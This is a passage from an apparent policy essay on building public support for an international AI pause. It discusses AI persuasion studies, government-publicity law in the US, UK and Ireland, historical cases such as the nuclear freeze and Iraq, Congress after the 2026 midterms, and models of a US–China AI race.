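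These effects also faded. The researchers questioned people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. People had probably forgotten many of the reasons they were given and had heard other arguments since. Researchers don't yet know whether repeating the conversations would make the effects last.

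A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, tested conversations about real British petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues say this earlier work showed that information-heavy conversations, which are good at changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to act. A government may therefore need a different kind of message to get voters to write to their senators than to improve a poll result.

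Both sides could use these tools in a fight over an AI agreement. A government could offer a chatbot that explains the inspection terms and, unlike a pamphlet, answers objections at any length. A small campaign group on either side could do the same without hiring canvassers. But even if both sides have equally good models, the companies that supply the models have an advantage, because they decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. A pause would bind some of those companies, and they could weaken the case for it just by making their models slightly more likely to refuse requests to argue for one.

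Opponents could also easily attack a government for using AI to change its citizens' minds while warning them about powerful AI. British ministers should be especially wary of this, since the UK's AI Security Institute funded the persuasion study.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning made people harder to persuade when they then talked to an AI that tried to change their views. Labelling a message as AI-written did not have this effect in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, perhaps because knowing who wrote a message doesn't give people a reason to resist it. Persuaders also have trouble getting people's attention, whereas participants in the main study were paid and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

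### A worked estimate

Suppose a government campaigns for an AI agreement before a national vote, and its opponents run an equally large campaign against it. Equal opposition is plausible, since political groups funded by the AI industry have already backed opposing sides in a New York congressional race, according to Fortune (2026). The example makes these assumptions:

- Support starts at 51 per cent, the share who favoured coordinating with other countries in the Fox News poll.
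- Each campaign reaches half of adults.
- Each moves support among the people it reaches by 6 points. This is generous, since it is nearly what professional canvassers achieved in long conversations.
- The effect shrinks by 17 per cent a month. At that rate, 12.9 points would fall to 1.9 in ten months.
- The government finishes six months before the vote, and its opponents finish one month before.

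Each campaign's effect on the day of the vote is

reach × effect per person × 0.83^months since it finished

The government gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 points at first, but only 1 point is left six months later. Its opponents also gain 3 points, and still have 2.5 of them at that time. Support therefore falls by 1.5 points, to 49.5 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

| Assumption changed | Government's gain | Opponents' gain | Net change | Final support |
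|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 49.5% |
| No opposing campaign | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | 52.0% |
| Both finish a month before the vote | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 51.0% |
| Government's messages are twice as persuasive | 1.9 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 50.4% |
| Government's messages move people by only 1 point | 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.3 | 48.7% |
| Both campaigns are twice as persuasive | 1.9 | 5.0 | −3.1 | 47.9% |
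| Effects fade as fast as the human persuaders' did | 0.5 | 2.2 | −1.7 | 49.3% |

Removing the opposing campaign would have the largest effect on the net change, adding 2.5 points. Timing has the next largest effect, at 1.5 points. If the government finished its campaign five months before its opponents, it would need messages about 2.6 times as persuasive as theirs to make up for the gap. Burnham began making his case more than a year before the Manchester summit, so he would have to keep repeating it to benefit by then.

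The example assumes that the two campaigns' effects add up and that each person hears from a campaign only once. If people remember the first argument better than later ones, going early would be less of a disadvantage.

Each change in the table moves support by less than 4 points, so starting support has much more influence on who wins. Starting support depends heavily on what people think the alternative is. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation, a far larger difference than a campaign in this example could make.

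## What may a government say, and what happens when it overstates?

Most messages move opinion by only a few points, so officials who want an AI agreement will be tempted to exaggerate, spend more public money or hide who is speaking. American, British and Irish rules let elected leaders argue for an agreement in their own names. They mainly restrict the use of public money and civil servants. Exaggeration is rarely illegal, but a government that exaggerates can lose the trust it needs for its next warning, as the British and American governments did after invading Iraq.

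### What American officials may do

Since 1951 Congress has barred agencies from spending federal money on "publicity or propaganda" inside the United States without its approval, according to Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, decides what those words cover. In *B-304228*, a ruling on the promotion of an education law, GAO applied the ban to covert propaganda, purely partisan activities and self-aggrandisement.

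A treaty campaign is most likely to get into trouble for covert propaganda. In 1987 the GAO found that a State Department office had used it to win support for the administration's Central America policy (*B-229069*). In 2015 the GAO faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for letting supporters post a message on social media without revealing that the agency had written it. Kennedy's White House helped plan a citizens' committee to support the test ban. A president who did the same today could get into trouble if federal staff secretly wrote the committee's material.

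The Anti-Lobbying Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, adds a second limit. Agencies may not spend appropriated money on advertisements, letters or other devices meant to influence members of Congress on legislation. Congress added the word "ratification" in 2002, so the Act now also covers treaties. In practice it stops agencies from asking the public to contact Congress but leaves them free to argue for the administration's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Congress with Appropriated Funds*. A president can therefore give speeches, put cabinet members on television and publish fact sheets about an AI treaty. A government web page with senators' phone numbers is much riskier. In a February 2026 letter released by Senator Padilla's office, two Democrats asked the GAO to rule on a White House page of that kind, which promoted an elections bill.

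The Act exempts any communication from that limit if the attorney general thinks that banning it might interfere with the conduct of foreign policy. An AI treaty is foreign policy, and the president appoints the attorney general, who would make that judgment.

Enforcement is generally weak. Nobody had been prosecuted under the Act in its first 70 years, according to the Justice Department's *Constraints Imposed by 18 U.S.C. § 1913 on Lobbying Efforts* (1989). No federal agency monitors government publicity, although members of Congress can ask the GAO to investigate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda* explains. The administration can also reject the GAO's conclusions, as the Justice Department (2004) did when the GAO objected to video news releases about Medicare.

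In late September 2026, television channels began showing advertisements that praised President Trump and carried the label "Paid for by the U.S. Government". A $20 million Homeland Security contract funded them (CBS News, *Judge declines to issue long-term ban on taxpayer-funded pro-Trump ads*, 2026). The White House compared them to the public service announcements of earlier presidents. On 28 October, a federal judge found that the advertisements probably broke the propaganda ban and temporarily blocked them (Foretek, *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*, 2026). Four weeks later, with the midterm elections over, she declined to extend the order. A New York judge had already refused a long-term ban in a similar case.

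The law on openly labelled advertising remains unsettled. An advertisement that explained an AI treaty's inspection clauses would be easier to defend legally than one that praised the president for negotiating them, and would probably annoy fewer people. In one survey, 86 per cent of Americans called the Trump advertisements inappropriate, according to Blaze Media's *Federal judge sides with Democrats against Trump taxpayer-funded ads* (2026).

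Government staff also have some protection. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the Department of Education had violated employees' free speech rights by rewriting their out-of-office emails to blame Democrats for a government shutdown (Cole, 2025, *Editing federal employees’ emails to blame Democrats for shutdown*).

### What British officials may do

Britain relies more on guidance than on courts. Under the UK Government's *Propriety and ethics*, official communications should concern the government's own responsibilities and be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical". They must also avoid party politics and justify their cost. But press officers have to present their minister's line, however controversial, while staying impartial. Democratic Audit's *The requirement for civil servants to “promote” government policy* (2015) argues that this inevitably makes them look partisan.

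As a politician, Burnham can call the present a tipping point in a speech, but civil servants who put the phrase on a poster would have to show that it was objective.

In the UK, the rules on government publicity tighten before votes. The UK Government's *General Election Guidance 2024* (2024) required departments to avoid competing with the election campaign for public attention. In the last 28 days before a referendum, a 2000 law stops ministers and publicly funded bodies from publishing arguments for either side. David Cameron's government avoided this restriction in 2016 by posting its £9.3 million leaflet for staying in the European Union several weeks before it took effect. The leaflet was lawful, but it infuriated opponents, and Cameron lost the referendum.

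### Ireland's stricter rule

In 1995 the Irish government asked voters to lift the constitutional ban on divorce. The government received £500,000 from parliament for publicity and planned to spend over £400,000 of it on advertisements and leaflets urging a Yes vote. Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in her favour four to one a week before the vote, according to The Irish Reports' *Patricia McKenna, Plaintiff, v. An Taoiseach and Others* (1995).

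Three of the four judges in the majority relied on citizens' right to equality, because opponents of divorce were helping to pay for a campaign against their own side. The fourth relied on the government's duty to run a referendum fairly. One judge saw no difference in principle between spending £500,000 and spending far more. The dissenting judge, Egan, said that nothing in the constitution prohibited the spending, so the decision was the government's to make.

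Under the ruling, ministers could still campaign for a Yes vote, give interviews and travel in official cars, and the government could still pay for neutral information.

Divorce passed by about 9,000 votes out of 1.6 million, and an opponent asked the courts to annul the result, but they refused. According to The Irish Times' *Evidence of effect on voters "speculative"*, one judge said nobody had shown that the unlawful campaign measurably influenced voters. Another added that the campaign had not been misleading, so a government can evidently break the McKenna rule without misleading voters.

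In 1998 Ireland set up an independent Referendum Commission, chaired by a judge, to inform voters. At first it had to publish the arguments for and against each proposal. A December 2001 law removed that duty, so the commission then had only to explain the proposal and encourage people to vote. A permanent Electoral Commission has since taken over.

Governments can find it hard to stay neutral even when a rule requires it. In 2012 the Irish government spent €1.1 million on information about a children's rights amendment. The High Court found the material balanced, according to The Irish Times' *Government in disregard of McKenna principles*, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed two days before the vote.

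### Voting twice on Nice and Lisbon

Ireland has held two referendums on each of two European treaties, reversing a No both times.

| Vote | Turnout | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, June 2001 | 35% | 453,000 (46%) | 529,000 (54%) |
| Nice, October 2002 | 49% | 906,000 (63%) | 535,000 (37%) |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 53% | 752,000 (47%) | 862,000 (53%) |
| Lisbon, October 2009 | 59% | 1,214,000 (67%) | 595,000 (33%) |

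In The Irish Times' *McKenna judgment was mistaken and was also central to Nice rejection*, former chief justice Thomas O'Higgins blamed the first Nice defeat mainly on the McKenna ruling, which he argued had silenced the government and left the No side to campaign almost alone. But the same ruling applied in 2002, when the Yes vote doubled. Ministers, parties and business groups had put in little effort the first time and worked much harder the second. The Irish Times' *McKenna judgment did not prevent effective campaign* similarly rejected the government's use of the ruling to excuse how badly it had informed people about an earlier referendum.

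The government also changed what it was offering. Many voters feared that the Nice Treaty would draw Ireland into a European army. In June 2002 the other EU leaders accepted a declaration that the treaty did not affect Irish military neutrality, and the second referendum amended the constitution to bar Ireland from joining an EU common defence. The number of No votes barely changed, so most of the swing probably came from people who had not voted in 2001.

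After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, EU leaders gave Ireland guarantees on neutrality, tax and abortion, and promised that every country would keep a European commissioner. The guarantees mostly reassured voters about things the treaty would not have done, but the promise about commissioners was a real concession. The No vote fell by 268,000 in the second referendum, so some No voters must have switched or stayed at home. The guarantees may have persuaded them, but Ireland had fallen into a severe financial crisis between the two votes, which made isolation within Europe look more dangerous.

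Critics said that governments were making people vote until they gave the right answer, and that nobody offers a second vote after a Yes. Defenders replied that more people voted each time, on better terms, and could have said No again. This defence is fairly strong for both treaties, but it depends on the new terms. A government that lost a vote on an AI pause could reasonably hold another if it had added an exemption for medicine or a firmer guarantee that China would stop too, but the critics would be right if it had only campaigned harder.

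### What the Iraq case did to trust

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that this meant short-range battlefield weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the CIA's published paper had left out many of the caveats in its secret assessment. American and British forces invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles.

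Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that the government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons had not deliberately distorted the intelligence, but had relied on it more heavily than its quality justified and left out warnings about how limited it was. Butler also thought the government was wrong to tell the public that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had written the dossier, because this drew the committee into a political argument. The AI Security Institute risks being drawn into politics in a similar way whenever a prime minister reads out its letters.

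Many people concluded that their leaders had lied. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons rose from about three in ten in mid-2003 to just over half by late 2005. The war was also going badly, which probably made people less forgiving.

In August 2013, distrust created by the British government's earlier warning about Iraq hurt a much better-founded warning about Syria. After a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, Cameron asked MPs to support military action in principle and published a carefully hedged letter from the Joint Intelligence Committee. He admitted that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. He lost by 285 votes to 272, though MPs also had other reasons to vote no. UN inspectors soon confirmed that sarin had been used.

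Governments can regain some trust by making claims that people can check. In early 2022 the American and British governments said that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Reporters brought up the earlier false claims about Iraq's weapons, but the warning proved correct when Russia invaded that February.

Overstated reassurance does similar damage. During an epidemic of mad cow disease, British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and one fed his daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human one. The official inquiry concluded that ministers had not lied, but that people felt betrayed. A government that tells voters it has AI under control risks the same reaction.

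### Fear with and without a remedy

An honest warning about AI may frighten people, and psychologists have studied when fear leads people to act. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some students also received a map to the health centre and help planning when to go. About 28 per cent of them got vaccinated, compared with 3 per cent of those who only read a booklet. The more frightening booklets made little difference to how many got vaccinated. But none of the students who received the map without any warning about tetanus got vaccinated.

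Later research broadly supports this combination. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled experiments on more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. A smaller 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, with stricter criteria for including studies, found that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. The analyses differ on whether fear alone has a weak effect or none, but both support offering a remedy.

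Most of these experiments concerned health, where people can protect themselves, for example by getting a vaccine. A voter can't pause AI on her own, so she has to believe that collective action would work. A campaign that describes loss of control at length and inspections in one line is therefore badly balanced. A campaign should also give her something to do, though American agencies would have to leave it to private groups to ask people to call their senators.

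### Being honest about AI

Officials can be specific without being alarmist. A minister could say that nobody can yet guarantee control of much stronger AI systems, that experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, and that a pause with inspections would allow time to find out. Those statements would still be true if no disaster came, whereas "We're at the tipping point" would become less credible each year that nothing visible happened.

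Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than politicians may fear. In experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Officials can give ranges for test results, such as how often a model broke its instructions. They should be warier of putting a number on the risk of extinction, because nobody has the data to support one.

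In 2010 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority upheld complaints that the government had overstated another long-term risk, climate change, in two advertisements based on nursery rhymes. It accepted that climate change was a serious problem, but found that the advertisements described future floods and droughts with more certainty than the science allowed.

### Should a state campaign on a disputed question?

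It seems wrong for a government to use citizens' own money to manufacture the consent it asks them for. Justice O'Flaherty made this argument in the McKenna case when he objected to spending taxes on a view that some taxpayers might find abhorrent. Secrecy makes the problem worse in a campaign about AI, because the government may have test results that its critics can't see and could choose to publish only the alarming ones.

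The case for letting governments campaign is that voters elect them to have policies and need to hear the reasons for those policies. O'Higgins thought that ministers had a duty to step in when voters misunderstood a proposal or opponents misrepresented it. Companies also try to influence voters. Ryanair and Intel both paid for Yes campaigns in Ireland's second referendum on the Lisbon Treaty. If governments kept quiet about an AI pause, voters would hear mostly from companies and wealthy donors.

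The objection is much stronger against publicly funded campaigns than against ministers' speeches. Opponents can answer a speech with their own, but they can't tax people to fund a rival campaign. The objection is also stronger in a referendum than in an ordinary treaty debate, where the legislature decides and the opposition has a platform. A government could meet most of it by leaving advocacy to ministers and parties and spending public money only on explanation. An independent body should write that explanation, since the Irish government's attempt to write neutral material in 2012 satisfied one court but not the next.

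## Can public support move a government that does not want an agreement?

A US president who does not want an agreement can refuse to negotiate one, and neither a majority in Congress nor a majority in the polls can force him to. Public pressure can still push him into talks he would rather delay, as it probably did with Ronald Reagan in 1982. It can also help Congress restrict AI inside the United States. Much less is known about China, where the government decides which opinions people may organise around.

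### The nuclear freeze and Ronald Reagan

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper.

Reagan took office the following January with plans for a nuclear build-up and was in no hurry to negotiate over long-range missiles. In June 1982 perhaps a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. Ten states voted on the freeze that year, and only Arizona rejected it. Support in national polls was usually around 70 per cent, though it dropped sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead.

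In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained 26 seats in that autumn's midterm elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Later that month it voted money for the MX missile, which a freeze would have stopped. Some moderate Democrats backed the missile in return for Reagan's promise to be more flexible in arms talks. The Senate rejected the freeze in October by 58 to 40. Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984.

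The historian Lawrence Wittner and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf both argue that the nuclear freeze movement changed Reagan's policy. The timing supports them. Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, when the movement was near its peak, and the talks opened at the end of June. He had also begun to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But opening talks commits a president to very little, and critics thought he had asked the Soviet Union for cuts it was bound to refuse.

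The freeze campaign probably hastened the start of talks, but the case for crediting it with the later treaty on medium-range missiles is much weaker, because other explanations fit better. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change of approach to about January 1984 and stresses his alarm after Soviet officials seemed to mistake a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack. Reagan also hated nuclear weapons for his own reasons, and his admirers say his arms build-up led Moscow to negotiate. The movement had lost much of its energy by the time Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, two years before the treaty.

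### The limits that 91 per cent wanted

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted. He would not have needed the Senate's approval, because such an exchange of promises is only a political commitment.

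Trump would not have needed to worry about voters either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned a YouGov poll with the advocacy organisation ReThink Media. According to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*, 91 per cent of Americans supported capping the two arsenals, including 89 per cent of Trump voters. In January NTI ran a 30-second television advertisement and put up posters across Washington quoting Trump's own statements against nuclear weapons. The campaign flattered Trump, the one person who could keep the limits, but they still lapsed.

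NTI concedes that few people knew much about the treaty's expiry or what it meant. A voter who told the poll they support caps in general could also easily agree with Trump, who said he wanted a better, more modern treaty instead. Critics of the old treaty could add that Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so American inspectors could no longer check Russia's numbers.

The freeze had less support in the polls than the New START limits, but its supporters held mass demonstrations, won state ballot measures and got members of Congress to vote on the record. There was no similar campaign for the limits in early 2026.

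### How large does a majority have to be?

The rule that 70 per cent support deters opponents is one level on a scale that Graham based on more than 500 surveys. The table shows this scale beside the American poll results on AI described earlier.

| Support | Influence Graham expects | AI question with about this much support |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely affects decisions | Banning stronger systems for now, when the alternative is mandatory standards (21%) |
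| 50–59% | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening | Coordinating AI rules with other countries (51%) |
| 60–69% | Affects policy even when powerful officials object | AI is developing too fast (64%) |
| 70–79% | Makes the political system act and deters opponents | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI (74%) |
| 80% or more | Sweeps all opposition away | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (80%) |

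On this scale, public demand for AI rules should already be close to irresistible, while support for an international pause is still far below that level. But 91 per cent support for nuclear limits did not overcome the opposition to them. Graham adds the conditions that political activists must know what the public thinks and must argue in words that fit what people already believe. These conditions can explain such failures, but they also make the scale hard to test, because one can blame almost any failure on poor communication afterwards.

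His account of how opinion works is more useful here than the exact percentages. He follows each issue through agenda-setting, negotiation, ratification and implementation, and criticises Putnam's model of two-level bargaining for leaving out the first and last of these stages. That gap matters a great deal when a government is unwilling, because Putnam's model starts with leaders who are already negotiating. The freeze seems to have had most of its effect at the agenda-setting stage.

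Graham also found that leaders usually judge public opinion by the politically active, who make up less than a tenth of the population, and mistake their views for everyone's. A president surrounded by technology executives could make this error about AI. Better polling might correct it, but a president can also know what the public wants and think the issue matters too little to hurt him politically.

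### What the midterms changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027. They will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 (CBS News, 2026), counting two senators who are not Democrats but sit with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). In the House, they had won at least 259 of the 435 seats by 2 December, with three races still open (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

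Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise hold them up with endless debate (a filibuster). Overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
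| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If the Democrats win all three open races, the number of House Republicans needed for an override falls from 31 to 28. In the Senate, an override needs eleven Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. Four seem within reach, since Josh Hawley and a few others already want Congress to act on AI. Thirteen Republican senators voted for New START in 2010, but a president lobbied for that treaty, and an override would require Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Trump boasted of his "total veto power" after the election, though he also said he was open to good ideas.

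The result can hardly be called a vote for AI regulation. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes it to anger over high prices and the Iran war and worry about corruption. Rob Wiblin thinks AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause, but he may be inclined to rate it highly because he hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk. The Democrats' plans for their first 100 days centre on living costs, health care and oversight of Trump. But lawmakers and their aides have also promised many bills on AI and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

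### Why Congress can't make a president negotiate

The Supreme Court said in 1936 that the president alone negotiates treaties, and it repeated the point in 2015. Congress could pass a law, even over a veto, declaring that the United States seeks an AI agreement with China. It could also set goals and pay for a delegation. But a president who didn't want a deal could send an envoy with terms that Beijing was sure to reject, and no court is likely to order him to make a better offer. Even if the talks succeeded, he could refuse to sign.

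Congress has much more power over what happens at home. In 1992, a year after the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons, Congress used a spending bill to halt American tests for nine months and tightly limit any tests after that. President George H. W. Bush, who wanted to keep testing, objected to the halt but signed the bill in the middle of an election campaign, partly because it also paid for a giant physics project in Texas. A test ban treaty had to wait for a president who didn't want the tests. Bush's successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt and negotiated the treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999.

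Wiblin suggests putting AI measures in the same kind of bill, the annual defence budget, because a president can't easily veto it. He would start with money for the government body that tests AI models. He also thinks large majorities in both parties would back measures against the theft of American models and the smuggling of chips to China, and that these would strengthen the US position in any later talks. Congress could also make AI executives answer questions under oath, and senators could vote down Trump's nominees for jobs that deal with AI. Wiblin doubts that all this would be enough, because none of it slows the companies down much.

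### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, want to slow the companies down a great deal. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would:

- permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place;
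- require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model;
- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Under Sanders' bill to ban AI "superintelligence", people who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

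The pause covers any system that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose wide-ranging risks, and companies had trained dozens of models that large by 2025. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. Taken literally, this rule could stop a company from retraining an existing model to fix a dangerous fault.

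The sponsors have already had to tighten their definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, which arguably describes today's chatbots. By the time they introduced the bill, they had changed the definition to AI that exceeds people in most areas.

The domestic pause would begin whether or not China stopped too. Americans have usually liked this kind of halt least, at least for nuclear tests. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Its chief executive had earlier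 urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal. The sponsors could answer that a country that has stopped its own companies can more credibly ask others to stop, but China might equally take advantage of the American pause and offer nothing in return.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Its 68 per cent support in a September poll won't help much if their own party is divided. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, is unsure whether moderate Democrats will back it, and Trump would almost certainly veto it in its present form. Sanders hasn't given up on Trump, telling NPR, "He changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Trump might prefer a narrower bill that takes effect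 only if China accepts the same limits, because he could present it as a deal he had won.

### China

Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out over AI. A committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, but it doesn't oppose the leadership. Officials learn what people think through petitions, online complaints, private polling and occasional protests.

Public pressure does sometimes influence the Chinese government. In a study published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for welfare help to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third replied. Requests that hinted at collective action, or at a complaint to higher officials, got replies 8 to 10 percentage points more often. The national government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of street protests in November 2022, though the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering.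 But the way county governments handle welfare requests is a poor guide to how the leadership would respond to pressure over a technology it considers vital to national power.

A Chinese freeze movement would also have trouble getting started. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

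Public anger can help Beijing in negotiations. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Chinese leaders sometimes let people protest against a foreign country to show that backing down would hurt them at home, and stop such protests when they want a compromise. If she is right, Putnam was too quick to say that entrenched dictatorships can't claim domestic opposition. Beijing could let people protest against American chip controls, then tell Washington that the Chinese public would never accept a pause that left America ahead.

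In China, scientists probably have more influence on AI policy than the public does. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has joined Western colleagues in calling for limits on dangerous systems. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting of senior leaders that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". A few months later his government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

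Outsiders don't know how Xi weighs those aims. "Controllable" may refer to the dangers that worry Yao, or mostly to the Party's control over what chatbots say. They also don't know whether China's refusal in September to consider a pause was a settled position or a reply to American executives who had no power to offer one. Few published polls have asked Chinese people about a pause, and it isn't clear that the answers would matter. An American president could find out more by making a serious private offer.

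### Could self-interest be enough?

Even if neither public can force its leaders to stop, the leaders might decide to stop for their own reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with a mathematical model of two rival countries. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries. The researchers chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI experts.

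The result depends on how bad the disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. A simplified version with partly invented numbers shows why. Suppose the two countries are equally strong, coming second is worth nothing, and a country that races while the other pauses wins nine times out of ten. Suppose also that the 15 per cent risk applies only if the winner was racing.

| Harm of disaster, as a multiple of the value of winning | When a country should pause |
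|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 3 | If the rival is at least 67% likely to pause |
| 5 | If the rival is at least 38% likely to pause |
| 10 | If the rival is at least 14% likely to pause |
| 22 or more | Whatever the rival does |

In the middle rows, both countries would rather pause together than race, but each has to trust the other. The more their leaders fear disaster, the less trust they need, so warnings about losing control of AI and better ways to detect cheating can partly substitute for each other.

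Roussel and colleagues found that two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and many people see the United States and China as roughly level. A pause becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. In one of their scenarios, the leading country pauses and the other speeds up to overtake it. They think the room for a moratorium is limited today but growing as concern spreads.

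The paper's evidence for that growth comes largely from open letters, expert statements and opinion polls. These don't show what Trump or Xi believes, and only the leaders' beliefs count in the model. The paper is also a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. A country that pauses in the model can still win, so the modelled pause is closer to a slowdown than to a lasting ban, under which nobody would win.

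The main objection is that a government could promise to pause and carry on in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would deal with this mainly by tracking AI chips and limiting the size of training runs. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and so many specialised chips. But as training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same level, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A few researchers with a better idea would be even harder to detect. A pause of two or three years would therefore be easier to police than one of twenty.

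### What a shock can change

Sudden events have moved Congress more than any argument about self-interest. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Another bipartisan pair proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would introduce independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News. Wiblin thinks the hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress.

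The hack didn't lead to a law restricting AI in the months that followed. It drew lawmakers' attention to shutdown switches and audits, which a country can adopt alone, more than to an agreement with China.

Nobody has measured how long the attention lasted, but other shocks suggest that it fades within months. After a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, Gallup found that 58 per cent of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales, up from the low forties a year earlier. By October 2013 the figure had fallen to 49 per cent. When the Senate voted on wider background checks four months after the shooting, about 90 per cent of the public supported them, but the bill got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

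A government can reverse its whole policy within months. In autumn 2010 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, extended the working lives of the country's nuclear power stations. Huge protests followed the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, and about two weeks after the accident her party lost power in a state it had governed for almost 58 years. By the end of June parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. The reversal was easier because an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, so Merkel didn't have to invent a plan.

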